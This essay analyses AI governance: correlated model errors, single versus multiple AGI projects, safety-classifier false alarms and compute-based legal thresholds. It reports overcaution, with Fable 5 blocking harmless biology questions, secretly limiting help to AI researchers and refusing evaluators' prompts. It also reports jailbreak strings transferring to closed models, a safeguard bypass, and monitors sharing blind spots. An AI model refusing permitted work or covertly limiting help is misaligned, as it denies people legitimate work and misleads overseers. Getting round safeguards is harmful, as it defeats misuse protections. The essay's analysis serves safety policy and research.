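Having several developers adds less protection if their models fail in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

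*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve. When models graded other models' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves. This matters for safety because developers increasingly use one AI system to check another, and a checker with the same blind spots will miss the same problems.

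The similarity extends to open-ended writing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training, then tried them on closed models. One set of attacks worked about two-thirds of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. The experiment supports the argument for open models, since researchers outside the companies needed access to model weights to find the flaw. It also shows that a weakness can affect much of an industry without affecting every company equally.

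Competition has therefore produced less variety among models than the number of developers suggests. Central control could eliminate less variety than its critics assume, but the existing variety may still be valuable.

### One project or several?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest case against concentration in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over restricting powerful AI to a few developers. If everyone depends on a few models, a flaw in one affects many users. Restrictions may also fail suddenly as AI becomes cheaper to build, leaving a society that relied on them without other defences.

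A recent discovery in cryptography illustrates the danger of relying on one system. Unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, according to VandeHei and Allen. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the government sees no immediate, widespread threat from such discoveries. But a practical attack would have threatened everyone who had adopted the standards.

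Resilience works best against harms that leave time to recover. When any developer could cause a catastrophe, each additional project adds to the danger. Suppose one well-funded project has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, while five smaller projects each have a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five loses control is 9.6%, nearly twice that of the single project.

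Suppose the danger is a cyberattack that any one working AI defence could stop, and each developer's system misses 20% of attacks. If five systems fail independently, only about 0.03% of attacks will get past them all. But if 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all five share, at least 5% will get through.

Several AI projects are safer than one if a single success is enough to protect everyone, but one project may be safer if a single failure is enough to harm everyone. Advanced AI could create both situations, so neither argument is enough to determine whether one project or several would be safer.

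Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that a single project would end racing among Western developers, but that its effect on the race with China is unclear. Combining the companies' computing power could speed up the United States, but other changes could slow it down, and China might accelerate in response.

The effect on security is also unclear. A single project could spend more on protecting its models and would have fewer systems to defend, though not necessarily fewer components. But it might provoke larger and earlier attacks. Governments could help several companies improve their security without merging them.

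The third point, power, counts more clearly against a single project. It would remove other Western developers from the frontier, reduce the rest of the world's access to advanced AI, and be closer to the US government. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would be bad for this reason, although it finds the overall balance very uncertain. It recommends trying to improve whichever arrangement emerges rather than trying to make a single project more likely.

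The concern is greatest if AI progress becomes extremely fast. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence can decide what the world does next, including whether to share its power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having several projects could greatly reduce this danger. However, several projects in a close race might take risks that a single project could avoid.

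Under a single project, Western AI companies would also no longer copy each other's precautions. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and nobody has measured the effect. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* leaves open whether such races to the top outweigh races to the bottom.

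As a compromise, a single project could handle only pre-training, the stage that uses vast amounts of data and computing power, and private companies could turn the resulting model into products. The companies could compete on price and quality without racing to train larger models. However, their products would share the original model's flaws, and someone would have to stop the project from using its control of pre-training for other purposes.

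Another possibility is to divide authority over AI instead of dividing its development. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes overlapping institutions that check one another, modelled on federalism and the separation of powers. A company might then answer to an auditor, a state regulator and a national agency. This offers more chances to catch a mistake, but could also slow decisions and impose three sets of compliance costs.

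Audits leave companies independent, so most objections to a single project do not apply to them. Audits could still create a smaller single point of failure if all six signatories of the White House accord hired the same auditor, because the auditor's tests would probably miss the same dangers at all six.

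## False alarms and misses in AI safeguards and legal thresholds

An auditor's test can miss a real danger or raise an alarm about a harmless model. AI developers already measure false alarms from the automated safeguards that screen users' requests to their products. Laws that single out powerful models can also produce both errors, and a single legal mistake affects a whole model or company.

### How often safeguards stop harmless requests

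Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous content and can stop the main model from answering. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version on 5,000 conversations from ordinary users. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic said this increase was not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduced the rate to 0.05%. A first check that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the first check never refuses anything itself. The paper gives 0.05% as the share of all traffic that the system flagged, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives it as the refusal rate for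 harmless queries. The two measures are nearly equal if misuse is very rare.

But if misuse is that rare, even a rate of 0.05% stops many more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 million conversations include 100 real attempts at misuse, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also stops about 5,000 harmless conversations, or 53 for each misuse it catches. The ratio depends heavily on how common misuse is, which is uncertain:

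| Real misuse | Harmless conversations stopped per catch, at 0.38% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 400 | 53 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4,000 | 526 |

Under the smoke detector principle, 53 false alarms per catch are worth accepting if each one takes somebody a few minutes and a miss could help somebody build a biological weapon.

The average also doesn't show that false alarms fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. If they were random, a person who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 39% chance of at least one.

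### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used much broader safeguards when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes real misuse and counts sessions rather than requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. But the company said it had tuned the safeguards to catch some harmless requests.

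Biology users were worst affected. An anonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, and the safeguards blocked 43. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered every question. The sample is small, but the result fits Anthropic's account in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

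In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Neither announcement gives the number of dangerous requests the new versions miss, so outsiders cannot tell how much of either reduction came from better detection. Some of the cybersecurity reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked.

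### Benchmarks of needless refusal

Researchers also test for needless refusal with standard sets of harmless prompts. XSTest, the first set designed for this purpose, has 250 prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In tests with OR-Bench, which has 80,000 such prompts, models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

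This trade-off can change between model versions, though. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge texts while playing people from various social groups. Needless refusals were less common in newer Llama and Qwen models than in older ones, but more common in newer Gemma models. One Gemma model refused 13% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive.

A refusal rate alone is weak evidence of how well a model separates dangerous requests from safe ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a toxin or protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

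Weidener and colleagues then scored each model by subtracting the share of harmless prompts it refused from the share of highest-risk prompts it refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and refused no more of the high-risk prompts than they did.

The score counts every refusal of a high-risk prompt as correct, which is questionable because those prompts describe legitimate research. A separate set of 15 clearly harmful requests avoids this problem. Seven models refused them every time, and three refused only once in 75 attempts.

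### Blocked researchers

A refusal does more damage in automated research than in a chat, because one blocked step can stop a sequence of experiments. Weidener and colleagues cite a test in which three of six models refused every protein-design task. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology or drug development. Security specialists also lose access to the stronger model for penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission).

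At launch, Fable 5 also limited how much it helped AI researchers with some work on building advanced language models, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The company soon apologised and made the limits visible. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), it explained that people cannot probe hidden safeguards, so these can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. I think Anthropic was right to give up that advantage, because a scientist who does not know that a safeguard has intervened may draw false conclusions about the model.

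Visible safeguards can also interfere with safety research. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A product's false alarms can therefore cause outside testers to miss real dangers.

Trusted-access schemes give vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic runs one for cybersecurity and another, in partnership with the US government, for the life sciences. Knowing who is asking gives the developer evidence beyond the request itself, so it can reduce false alarms and misses at the same time, much as a second signal helps T cells. But for now only some US organisations can use the most capable model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and students or small foreign laboratories may struggle to prove their good intentions. These schemes also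 let the developer decide who may examine its product closely.

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, propose protection for researchers who test models without the developer's approval. Companies' terms of service often forbid the tests needed to find dangerous behaviour, and researchers who run them risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises:

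- A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who test in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws.
- A technical safe harbour would protect those people's accounts, with independent bodies such as universities helping to decide who qualifies and a fair appeal for anyone the company suspends.

Independent vetting matters because people with bad intentions can pose as researchers. A company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor, so full protection would need legislation. Biologists would still need trusted access, since a safe harbour would not require a company to switch off any safeguards.

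### Laws that count training compute

Governments have to decide which models to regulate before they know which are dangerous. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Developers can predict this number before training starts. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of text fragments it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments would need about 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

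| Law | Applies above | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None | Assess and reduce serious risks, test the model, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Strictest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's, but report incidents within 72 hours |

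The model in the example would fall under the EU's rules for high-risk general models but not under the American ones. The EU's threshold is also less rigid, because a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose the risks in question, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as high-risk.

### Advanced models below the line

The American threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some of the most advanced models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's figure includes the training that follows the initial stage. California's law also counts that training, so the figure can be compared with the legal threshold.

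Despite Kaplan's statement, these laws could still apply to Anthropic. The statement covers most models, not all, and a reply to backslashN's post points out that Fable 5 may have used more. A company with one model above the threshold still has duties under California's law, but it does not have to publish the required report for a model below the threshold.

The legislators had reason to expect training compute to grow. In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to Willison (2025). Developers have since learned to get more from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

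Training compute also doesn't include the computing power a model uses while it works. The UK AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that AI agents score higher on tests when they can use more of this computing power.

A compute threshold can also burden harmless models. A company might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train an inefficient model that can do nothing new, and more companies will be able to do so as chips become cheaper. Raising the threshold would spare these harmless models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. For now the burden is modest because the American laws mostly require documents and reports, but the same threshold would do much more harm if it triggered a ban.

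### Other markers of danger

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code. According to his figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The scores are not exactly comparable because the tests used different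 settings.

Kaplan warns that such a limit could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could make models more likely to behave in ways nobody intended. He would add measures of a finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power.

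Each marker has its own blind spot:

| Marker | Dangerous models it may miss | Harmless models it may catch |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Efficiently trained ones | Large, inefficient ones |
| Pretraining loss | Ones that improved through reinforcement learning | Ones that predict text well but do little else |
| Tests of ability | Ones whose abilities the testers failed to bring out | Ones that do well on tests but not in real use |
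| AI's share of AI research | Ones that are dangerous in another field, such as biology | Ones that do only routine research work |
| Developer's revenue | Ones from small companies | Ordinary ones from large companies |

Tests of ability most closely measure what regulators care about, but they are expensive and nobody can run them before the model exists. Compute is better for choosing which models to test than which to restrict. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and 4 are dangerous. A low compute threshold selects 40 for testing, including all 4. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, regulators will restrict 3.6 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones on average. If they instead restricted all 40, they would restrict 36 harmless ones. Anthropic's newer classifiers save effort in the same way.

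### Reducing both errors

Better tests help most because they can reduce both false alarms and misses at once. They probably require outside evaluators to have access to a model before its developer adds safeguards.

Graded responses make the remaining errors less harmful. A weaker answer from Opus 4.8 is less of a loss than no answer, so a developer can justify a more sensitive classifier. The US government took a much blunter approach to Fable 5 on 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards. It imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut the model down for everyone until 1 July.

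According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same software flaws, which would make the shutdown largely a false alarm. This is the company's own account, but it published the names of the models it tested. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #173*, argued that the government was demanding an impossible fix, because a model that can write secure code can also recognise insecure code. Anthropic did add a classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless programming more often.

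Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a severity scale for such reports. The scale would rate each bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. A minor bypass could then lead to a routine correction, and only the worst cases would lead to a shutdown.

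Appeals mainly correct false alarms, and they work only if people know that a safeguard or rule has stopped them and why. They can also improve detection. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to refine its classifiers, and a regulator could similarly learn from developers who contest a designation. Someone other than whoever made the decision should hear the appeal, because a company or agency has little incentive to publicise its own mistakes.

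Expiry dates matter most for compute thresholds, which efficiency gains can make obsolete within a year or two. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. California requires an annual review of its definitions from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. If a threshold lapsed unless officials renewed it, they would have to justify it with recent evidence, which nobody has had to do for most entries on the US list of dangerous pathogens. But a political deadlock could then end the protection while the threat remained. Legislators could avoid this by letting the threshold expire but keeping the power to designate individual models.
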